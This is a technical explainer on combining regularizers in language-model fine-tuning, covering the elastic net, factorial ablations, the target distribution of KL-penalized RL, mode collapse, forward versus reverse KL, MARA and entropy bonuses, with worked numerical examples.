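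Neither penalty is redundant given the other. No ridge weight produces the last row. With a lasso weight of 2, (0.5, 0.5, 0) is a solution, but so are (1, 0, 0) and every point between them, so the result depends on the algorithm. The reward in the earlier three-output example left the same kind of tie, between always giving A and splitting evenly between A and B. A very small amount of the second penalty breaks the tie. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, note that a lasso with a tiny ridge component performs much like the lasso but doesn't behave erratically when predictors are highly correlated.

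With both penalties, the sum b₁ + b₂ fell to 1, further below 2 than under either penalty alone. Zou and Hastie call this double shrinkage and found that it adds bias while doing little to reduce variance. They correct it by multiplying the coefficients by 1 + q, which gives 1, 1 and 0 in this example. They call the uncorrected version the "naïve" elastic net and the corrected one the elastic net.

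They compared the methods on four kinds of simulated data, with 50 datasets of each kind. The table gives the median prediction error, so lower is better.

| Simulated data | Lasso | Ridge | Naïve sum | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predictors, of which 3 matter | 3.06 | 4.49 | 5.70 | 2.51 |
| 8 predictors that matter equally | 3.87 | 2.84 | 2.73 | 3.16 |
| 40 predictors, of which half matter | 65.0 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 56.6 |
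| 3 groups of 5 near-copies, plus 25 irrelevant predictors | 46.6 | 64.5 | 45.9 | 34.5 |

The elastic net beat the lasso every time, by the largest margin where some predictors were near-copies of others. But ridge alone beat the elastic net in the two middle rows, by a wide margin in one of them. So even in this textbook case, whether two overlapping penalties beat one depends on the problem.

The naïve sum did worst in the first row, even though it includes the lasso as the case q = 0 and so would have done at least as well as the lasso with perfect tuning. This is probably because Zou and Hastie had only 20 validation observations for choosing the weights, and a second weight gives more room to choose badly.

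### Regularization cocktails

A larger precedent comes from neural networks for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) trained a plain nine-layer network with combinations drawn from 13 regularizers, including weight decay, dropout and several kinds of data augmentation. For each of 40 datasets, an automatic search chose which regularizers to use and how strongly to apply them. The chosen combinations, or "cocktails", did better than any single regularizer, with p-values of 0.001 or below in every pairwise comparison. They often included at least one regularizer from each family, and no regularizer was in all 40.

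This is good evidence that no single regularizer in the set could replace the mixture, but weaker evidence that the mixture needs many regularizers. The researchers also tried a fixed set of the five most frequently chosen regularizers, with strengths tuned for each dataset. By their published scores, the full mixture beat this smaller set on 23 datasets, lost on 15 and tied on 2.

The cocktail was also allowed a longer search. Each search stopped after four days or 40 trials per adjustable setting, whichever came first, so the cocktail, with 19 settings, could run up to 760 trials, while a regularizer with one setting could run up to 40. Kadra and colleagues measured the final scores on separate test data, which guards against reporting a lucky validation score, but part of the cocktail's advantage could still come from the longer search.

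### Four explanations for a gain from stacking

When adding B to A improves the results of fine-tuning, there are four main candidates for the reason.

Adding regularizer B may change the target distribution, as adding a ridge penalty changes the lasso's solution. The improvement then comes from the new objective and would remain even if training optimized that objective perfectly.

B may cover a failure that A does not. *SLMFix* (2025), for example, used two rewards to train small language models to repair faulty programs. One was a score from a static validator, which checks a program without running it, and the other was a score for similarity in meaning. Training on either score alone gave excellent results on that score but serious losses on the others. Using both gave a better balance.

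B may improve how training reaches the best policy, even if that policy is the same with or without B. For example, B could keep the policy from losing a rare solution before the optimizer has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

The gain may instead be an artifact, and two kinds are common. One comes from extra tuning. Suppose B does nothing, and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A developer who tries five weights for A and reports the best score can expect it to be 1.16 points above average. Trying each of those weights with five weights for B takes 25 runs, and the best score can then be expected to be 1.97 points above average, so B appears to add 0.8 points.

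The other artifact arises when the metric measures the same thing as the added reward. If *SLMFix* had reported only the validator's score, training on that score alone would have looked excellent. A novelty reward for avoiding repeated phrases will almost certainly improve a diversity measure that counts repeated phrases. That improvement may mean little, as with the stories from Olmo 3, whose wording became more varied while their content became more alike.

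Each explanation makes a prediction that an experiment can check:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Different target | Solve a problem with few outputs exactly | The optimum with both terms is one that no weight on A produces |
| Another failure covered | Repeat the comparison where that failure cannot occur | B's gain disappears |
| Better path | Train much longer, or switch B off partway | The gain shrinks with longer training, or outlasts B |
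| Extra tuning | Give A alone as many trials as the pair | The gain disappears |
| Matching metric | Score the outputs with an unrelated measure | The gain disappears |

For instance, if B's benefit comes from guarding against a reward model's mistakes, that benefit should vanish when a reliable program checks the answers instead. The explanations can also both be true. For example, the ridge part of the elastic net changes the target, which prevents an arbitrary choice between identical predictors.

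Differences in tuning can look like large differences between methods. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, reexamined optimizers whose developers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the alternatives were only about 1.1 times as fast. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training, so a comparison of unfinished runs can't show whether the one ahead will produce the better final model.

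### The two-by-two design

An ablation that removes one term at a time from the full set never includes a run without any of them. A factorial design tests the combinations. With two terms it needs four runs: neither, A, B and both. The interaction is

both − A − B + neither

or, equivalently, B's gain in the presence of A minus its gain alone. The following scores are invented, and higher is better.

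| Case | Neither | A | B | Both | B's gain alone | B's gain with A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40 | 50 | 46 | 56 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Overlapping | 40 | 50 | 46 | 51 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Synergistic | 40 | 50 | 46 | 62 | 6 | 12 | +6 |

Removing one term at a time can hide an overlap. If a model scores 50 with either regularizer A or B alone and 51 with both, removing either one lowers the score by only one point. A reader might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would lower the score by 11, to 40.

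Interactions are harder to measure than simple gains. An interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction has one of 4, and the −5 in the table could easily be chance. Reducing that to 1 point would take 16 runs of each combination.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied this design to five changes to a small language model's architecture and optimizer, which can overlap just as regularizers can. Testing every combination would have required 32 configurations, so Sengupta trained a balanced half of them, twice each. A gate on the attention layers reduced the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but made almost no difference when averaged over the other combinations. An ablation from the bare baseline would therefore have made the gate look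 worth including.

The large gains in that study were mostly additive, but those from the optimizer Muon and a hybrid attention design overlapped. The hybrid reduced the loss by an estimated 0.049 without Muon but only 0.024 with it. Because the study tested only half of the combinations, certain effects always occur together in its runs, a problem called aliasing. The overlap between Muon and the hybrid therefore can't be separated from a joint effect of the other three changes, even by repeating the same runs.

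*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a larger overlap. It measured how much computing power each of several improvements to language-model training saved on its own. Multiplying these savings predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

Redundancy depends on what the terms can do at any weight, so even a perfectly measured interaction at the chosen weights doesn't settle it. Suppose the additive case in the table used a weight of 0.05 on A, and that raising this weight to 0.1 lifts A's score alone from 50 to 56. Then B adds nothing to the score that retuning A wouldn't, even though the interaction is zero. But if no weight on A gives more than 50, B isn't redundant even in the overlapping case, because it adds one point that retuning A can't.

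### Comparing frontiers at equal tuning budgets

Fine-tuning usually has at least two goals, quality and diversity, and a regularizer that improves one often reduces the other. When that happens, comparing two single settings doesn't show which is better. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in text generators trained by an adversarial method, in which a second network tries to tell generated text from real text. Early papers on the method reported better quality than ordinary language models. But lowering a language model's temperature, which controls how random its samples are, also raises their average quality. On a synthetic benchmark where lower scores are better, four adversarial models scored between 6.91 and 8.74. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 near zero, where it produces almost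 the same text every time.

The better approach is to vary the temperature and plot quality against diversity for each model. If the curves don't cross, the model whose curve is higher is better at every level of diversity. If they cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the user needs. Caccia and colleagues found that the ordinary models were better over the whole range. The same check applies to an entropy bonus. If raising the sampling temperature after ordinary training gives equal diversity at equal quality, the bonus has added nothing.

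For regularizers, the developer also has to vary the training weights. The frontier of a method is the set of its results that no other setting beats on both measures. In this invented example, A is a KL penalty:

| Setting | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A at 0.02 | 80 | 20 |
| A at 0.05 | 76 | 32 |
| A at 0.10 | 70 | 42 |
| A at 0.20 | 60 | 50 |
| A at 0.05 with B, first scenario | 70 | 42 |
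| A at 0.05 with B, second scenario | 75 | 42 |

In the first scenario, B seems to raise diversity by ten points and lower quality by six when compared only with A at 0.05, but doubling the weight on A does the same. In the second scenario, B improves the frontier because A alone reaches a quality of only 70 at that level of diversity. The example assumes that a heavier KL penalty increases diversity. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in summarization, so a developer has to run the sweep rather than infer its shape from theory.

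An ablation must give each method the same number of tuning attempts, even if one has more settings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, show how to control for this in their reanalysis of min-p, a sampling rule that discards tokens much less likely than the top one. Its developers had claimed that it gave higher quality and diversity than other rules. For each rule, Schaeffer and colleagues drew N settings at random, kept the best score on grade-school mathematics, and averaged over 150 repetitions, for N from 1 to 100. With equal N, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. The choice of settings also affected the human ratings. In a second study by min-p's developers, min-p beat the other rules only at high temperatures, which were poor choices because its own quality and diversity were both higher at a more moderate temperature.

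Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is still unfair if the trials cover the wrong range. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so using one value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer its own search range and showed that changing the ranges could reverse published rankings. Combined regularizers can need adjustment too. In the elastic net, adding a ridge penalty to the lasso caused too much shrinkage until Zou and Hastie corrected for it. A developer who adds an entropy bonus should therefore tune the KL weight separately with and without the bonus.

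These tests take many runs, because each combination of training weights needs its own. Three terms at four weights each make 64 combinations, or 128 runs if each is run twice. A developer who can do only a few runs and wants to know whether B is redundant should first try other weights on A, since a better weight there can account for the whole apparent gain from B.

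## The KL penalty and the narrow optimum it defines

The KL penalty's target distribution is the policy that perfect training would reach, and it can be derived in a few lines of algebra. It depends on the reward, the reference model and the penalty's weight β. With common settings, it can put nearly all of its probability on a single output.

### Deriving the target distribution

With the KL penalty as the only regularizer, the objective for one prompt is

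J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Taking −β outside both sums and combining the logarithms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · [log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β))]

The quantity π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) is not yet a probability, because its values don't generally add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all outputs. Dividing by Z produces a proper distribution,

G(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

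and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖G)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals G and negative otherwise, so only G maximizes the objective. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the identity is also useful when the model can't represent G, because maximizing J over any set of policies means finding the member of that set with the smallest reverse KL from G.

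In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C is wrong. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the weights of A and B by e^10, about 22,026, and leaves C's unchanged. Dividing by Z gives a target distribution of 62.5% A, 37.5% B and about 0.001% C. This target scores 0.978 on the objective, compared with 0.974 for an even split between A and B and 0.931 for always giving A.

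When the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model is right with probability c, the target is right with probability c·e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c·e^(1/β)). Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% accuracy takes a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right 50% of the time. By the same formula, going from 50% to 99.9% takes a β of about 0.14. Lowering β much further, for example to 0.001, can add almost nothing to the target's accuracy. As β approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up.

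### The target as a Bayesian update

The formula for G has the same form as Bayes' rule. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as the prior, e^(R/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior. Fine-tuning then means updating the probabilities the model already assigns to text to reflect what people want. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the equivalence and notes that the same calculation underlies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is hard to sample from.

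Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why RLHF needs the penalty. Without it, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, or some mixture of outputs if several tie. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had tried every possible output. They also separate two causes of failure in fine-tuning, a badly defined target and training that doesn't reach a good one.

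Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. The Bayesian reading supports this only when the evidence is weak, since a posterior can be as narrow as any other distribution. Setting β to 0.1 raises e^R to the tenth power, which is equivalent to counting one piece of evidence ten times. At β = 0.001, the same evidence is counted a thousand times, which overwhelms almost any prior. They acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β.

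### How reward gaps and reference odds combine

GX-Chen and colleagues examine the narrowness by comparing two outputs under the target. Z cancels in the ratio, which leaves

log[G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

Suppose the reference model gives both outputs the same probability. The first term is then zero, and the odds in favor of the higher-scoring output are e raised to the reward gap divided by β:

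| Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,026 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ to 1 |

Extreme odds are useful in the bottom row if the reward gap separates right answers from wrong ones. They are harmful in the middle row, where a learned reward model may score two equally good stories 0.1 apart for no reason a reader would recognize. At β = 0.001, that gap gives odds of e^100 to 1, so the target policy practically never produces the lower-scoring story. The table also shows that the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since multiplying both by ten leaves the target unchanged.

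GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula by training a policy with 100 possible outputs for 3,000 steps. With a small β, the policy collapsed onto the highest-scoring output. With a large β, it covered the good outputs better, though still imperfectly, and left more probability on the bad ones.

If the two rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and β does not affect the ratio. This is usually the case for correct answers under verifiable rewards, since each one earns 1. A correct solution that is 15 times as likely as another under the reference model stays 15 times as likely under the target at every β. Lowering the penalty therefore can't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

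Whether this is mode collapse depends on the standard of comparison. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to be likely, and a target with 15-to-1 odds may fail that test. But the target keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers, so any lack of variety among them predates reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that the objective is "designed to mode collapse" fits cases where rewards differ slightly by accident better than cases where they tie exactly.

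Exact ties raise a different problem when β is small. In the three-output example with β = 0.001, the target scores 0.9998 on the objective and a policy that always gives A scores 0.9993. The target is still the unique optimum, but sampling noise can easily hide such a small difference.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which output wins. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which output 1 has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while output 2 has a reward of 1 but a log probability of −5.95. Output 1 therefore starts out e^1.9, or 6.7, times as likely. The two are equally likely under the target when the reward gap divided by β equals 1.9, which gives β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.132. The formula gives these odds on either side of that value:

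| β | More likely output | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (more familiar, lower reward) | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | neither | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 (less familiar, higher reward) | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 | about 10¹⁰ to 1 |

In the simulation, the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. So some value of β keeps both outputs, but it suits only this pair. If the rewards were 0.9 and 1 with the same reference probabilities, the balancing value would be 0.053. A developer picks one β for thousands of prompts, each with many acceptable outputs, and cannot tune it to balance them all.

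### Amplified majorities and lopsided reference models

Reward gaps also come from disagreement among raters. Suppose 80% of people prefer output y and 20% prefer y′. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4. Dividing by β turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. With β = 0.1 that is 4^10, about a million to one, so the target gives y 99.9999% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* for both RLHF and DPO, and report that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The same formula applied to other majorities gives the following shares, with the two outputs equally likely under the reference model:

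| Raters who prefer y | Target at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At the smallest weight, the model almost always chooses the option that only slightly more than half of raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues expect this to harm problem-solving as well. If 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% another, the model may try the first method every time, even on a problem that only the second can solve.

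Amplifying the majority preference can sometimes help. Slocum and colleagues used data in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and they note that much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, a policy that follows the majority filters out that error. But the formula treats a rater's carelessness and a real difference of opinion the same way. Soft Preference Learning, the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy part of the KL penalty a separate weight.

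Raising β to 1 stops the amplification but gives the reference model more influence. The target odds are then the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's. Suppose 60% of raters prefer coffee to tea as a drink suggestion. If the reference model suggests coffee ten times as often as tea, the target suggests coffee 94% of the time. If the reference model suggests tea ten times as often as coffee, that figure falls to 13%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It comes from a lopsided reference model, so unlike majority amplification, it doesn't require a small β. They show that replacing KL with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias, because the reference probability remains a factor in the target.

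To measure how unevenly real reference models assign probability, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities within each pair. One response was usually vastly more likely than the other. This comparison probably overstates the problem because, as they note, the probability of a text falls exponentially with its length, so a long answer can be millions of times less likely than a short one even when the model often gives long answers. The total probability of all the answers that suggest tea matters more to a user than the probability of one particular wording.

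Their remedy rewards entropy among responses to which the reference model gives a reasonable probability, and keeps the KL penalty for all others. They needed this restriction because rewarding entropy everywhere gave OPT-1.3B's text a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of over 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty.

### Does reverse KL seek modes?

A common explanation for the narrowing is the direction of the divergence. The KL penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's outputs, while forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual account, which it credits to Minka (2005), that reverse KL is mode-seeking and concentrates on one likely kind of output, while forward KL covers all likely kinds. If so, replacing reverse KL with forward KL should preserve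 diversity.

The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where the two-peaked distribution has almost none, so the best fit covers one peak and avoids the valley between the peaks. Forward KL heavily penalizes missing any part of the distribution, so the best fit stretches over both peaks and the valley. These compromises are necessary only because a bell curve can't have two peaks. A flexible model can match the distribution exactly, which brings both divergences to zero. When GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a distribution whose probabilities they could adjust freely, minimizing either divergence recovered both peaks.

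There is a second reason why the usual account doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. It describes fitting a fixed distribution, but a penalty also helps define the distribution that training is trying to fit. Replacing reverse with forward KL in the penalty changes the target to

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this new objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed distribution. A forward-KL penalty therefore need not have the covering behavior that its name suggests.

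The two targets do differ in shape. Suppose that A earns 1, B earns 0.9 and C earns 0 in the three-output example. Solving for Λ gives:

| β | Reverse-KL target: A, B, C | Forward-KL target: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.9%, 18.1%, 0.001% | 79.7%, 18.4%, 1.9% |
| 0.01 | 99.997%, 0.003%, about 0% | 96.9%, 2.9%, 0.2% |
| 0.001 | about 100%, 2 × 10⁻⁴²%, about 0% | 99.7%, 0.3%, 0.02% |

As β falls, both targets concentrate on A, but B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL and exponentially under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, a thousand samples would include about 29 of B with forward KL and probably none with reverse KL. Forward KL therefore keeps more probability on an answer whose reward is slightly lower, but it also leaves more on the wrong output. If A and B earn the same reward, both targets keep the reference odds of 5 to 3, so forward KL does not make a rare answer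 more likely in an exact tie.

The first version of the paper, from October 2025, argued that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and not on the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), calls the regularizer's role "more nuanced", because the regularizer shapes the target and also determines which divergence training minimizes. The revised wording fits the table better, but the paper still concludes that both directions of KL often concentrate probability on a single high-reward region.

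The argument from flexibility also has limits. Dymetman built a small model that can't represent its target, and in this case reverse KL did seek modes. The model's outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model picks each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third token can't depend directly on the first. Trained with β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to a single sequence.

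Minimizing the forward KL from the filtered model within the same restricted family gave a policy that kept much more variety, but only 39% of its outputs were correct, compared with about 35% for the base model. When a model lacks the capacity to be both varied and correct, the choice of divergence only determines which of the two it loses.

Dymetman then removed the restriction, so the model could represent the target exactly. The model still collapsed at small β when training started from the base model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which shows that the path training took had caused it.

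Large language models can represent far more than this toy model, but nobody knows how close they come to a given target. Similar doubts apply to distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), the two directions of KL are equivalent only with enough capacity and exact optimization, and distillation rarely has either. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL tends to make the smaller model's entropy lower than the larger one's, but that this bias disappears when the mismatch between them is too large. The mode-seeking account can therefore still be right about a model that falls short of its target, which may be why *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns to other divergences to limit diversity collapse.

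### MARA: correcting the reward instead of adding a term

If the target is too narrow, a developer can change the reward until the target is broad. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which needs only a few extra lines of code. In each batch, MARA selects the outputs whose reward is at least some threshold and takes the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Every output y above the threshold then receives a new reward,

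R(z) + β · log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]

while the others keep their original reward. The less likely a good output is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the example where A and B both earn 1 and β is 0.1, A is the anchor and B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 · log(0.5/0.3) = 1.051. That is just enough to offset the reference model's preference for A, and the target becomes an even split.

The threshold determines which outputs are treated as equally good, so a low one can erase real differences. If it lets through both outputs in the pair with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the anchor is the one that earns 0.75, because the reference model assigns it a higher probability. At β = 0.01, the better output's reward then falls from 1 to 0.769, and the target distribution gives the two equal probability. For tasks without a natural cutoff, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile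 of the rewards in the batch.

In their simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random and write the answer in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, at weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the runs they show ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced both numbers about equally often.

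MARA clearly worked on this task, but the target distribution doesn't fully explain why the ordinary runs failed. Because 1 and 2 earn the same reward, the target keeps the base model's odds between them. It can't favor 2 if the base model favors 1, so the runs that settled on 2 did not reach their target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes another cause. In gradient ascent on the reward alone, the push on each answer is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. If A has probability 0.5 and B 0.3, and both have an advantage of 0.2, their pushes are 0.10 and 0.06, so A's lead grows. The paper's correction divides each reward by how often that answer appears in the group. Its analysis omits the KL penalty's pull towards the reference odds, but that pull is weak when β is 0.001.

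In a less artificial test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model and no entropy bonus. They added MARA to a method similar to RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. They then generated ten answers to each open-ended test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. The last column estimates how many of the ten answers are meaningfully different.

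| Model | Reward in training | Reward on test prompts | Distinct n-grams (EAD) | Embedding distance | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

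MARA improved the test reward, the n-gram score and the number of different answers, but slightly lowered the training reward. Each figure in the last column has a standard error of about 0.25. The forward-KL version leads RLOO by roughly twice the uncertainty in the difference, but the reverse-KL version leads by less than that uncertainty. Embedding distance did not improve, and every trained model remained below the base model on that measure. There is therefore stronger evidence for more varied wording than for more varied meaning.

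A third test used models that write molecules as strings of text. The goal was to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible with 10,000 evaluations. In the main comparison, MARA found more than the standard algorithm, REINVENT, on both tasks and at both quality thresholds. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried three values of the scaling factor for the reward. When each method used its best value, MARA led in three of the four comparisons and REINVENT led in the other, so part of MARA's original advantage came from the choice of scaling factor.

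MARA uses no measure of how different two outputs are, which suggests that a developer can gain diversity without stacking a separate term on the KL penalty. Yet the correction does something very close to adding one. For a good output, the corrected reward minus the KL charge is

R(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = R(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y)

The output's own reference probability cancels, leaving a constant plus −β log π(y). The second term averages to β times the policy's entropy. MARA thus turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus of the same weight for outputs above the threshold and keeps the penalty for the rest. Changing β in the ordinary objective cannot do this, because β does not affect the odds between equally rewarded outputs.

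The resulting target gives equal probability to every good text, so an idea with a thousand acceptable wordings gets a hundred times the probability of an idea with ten. This didn't matter in the 1-or-2 task, where any piece of reasoning can precede either number, but it could matter in creative writing. MARA also corrects rewards only for outputs sampled during training. An ordinary entropy bonus has both limits, and because it has no threshold, it also raises the probability of bad outputs.

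## The entropy bonus, and what it changes beside a KL penalty

A KL penalty contains both an entropy bonus and a term that favours outputs likely under the reference model, and raising β strengthens both. A separate entropy bonus strengthens only the entropy term, so adding one can produce target distributions that changing β alone cannot.

### Splitting the KL penalty

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

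KL(π‖π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − H(π)

The first part is the cross-entropy, which is low when the policy mostly produces text to which the reference model gives high probability. For the policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the earlier example, the cross-entropy is 0.887. Subtracting the entropy of 0.802 leaves a KL divergence of 0.085.

Cross-entropy on its own would narrow the policy drastically, because a policy minimizes it by always giving the reference model's single most likely output. The entropy part works against this, and with equal weights the two parts balance exactly when the policy matches the reference model. An added entropy bonus of weight λ changes the balance:

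J(π) = E[R(y)] + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) + (β + λ) H(π)

### The target with both terms

The derivation follows the same steps as for the KL penalty alone. Taking −(β + λ) outside the sum gives

J(π) = −(β + λ) · Σ π(y) · [log π(y) − (R(y) + β log π_ref(y)) / (β + λ)]

and the policy that maximizes this is

G(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/(β+λ)) · e^(R(y)/(β+λ)) / Z

The bonus appears twice in this formula. It divides the reward by a larger number, which a heavier KL penalty would also do. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1, which brings them closer together. The three-output example, in which A and B earn 1 and C earns 0, separates the two effects:

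| Weights | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.001% | 1.67 to 1 |
| β = 0.2 | 62.4% | 37.4% | 0.17% | 1.67 to 1 |
| β = 0.1, λ = 0.1 | 56.2% | 43.5% | 0.24% | 1.29 to 1 |

Doubling β and adding the entropy bonus both make the wrong answer more likely. The entropy bonus also moves the right answers closer to an even split, whereas doubling β leaves the odds between them unchanged.

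*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same target and compares it with the reference model:

log[G(y)/π_ref(y)] = R(y)/(β+λ) − (λ/(β+λ)) · log π_ref(y) − log Z

Without the bonus, the middle term is zero and the change in an output's probability depends only on its reward. The bonus makes rarer outputs gain more, because the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. The paper presents this effect as a way to counter a "rich-get-richer" tendency among correct solutions.

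### When the bonus is redundant

Let π_flat be the reference model with every probability raised to the power β/(β+λ) and rescaled to add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the objective is then

J(π) = E[R(y)] − (β + λ) · KL(π‖π_flat)

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus together are therefore exactly equivalent to a single KL penalty, with weight β + λ, towards a flattened reference model. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the flattened one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, a theorem that *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces back to at least 1978. The bonus thus moves the reference model no further than the added entropy requires. For example, raising the entropy of the distribution 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9 from 0.36 to 0.9 with the smallest possible KL divergence gives about 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62.

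Whether the bonus is redundant depends on what the developer can adjust. With the uniform reference model discussed earlier, the bonus is redundant because flattening a uniform distribution leaves it unchanged. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar et al., 2019) and *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2024) both treat entropy regularization as the special case of a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The first paper adds that a uniform reference is hard to justify when there are very many possible actions, as there are in writing text.

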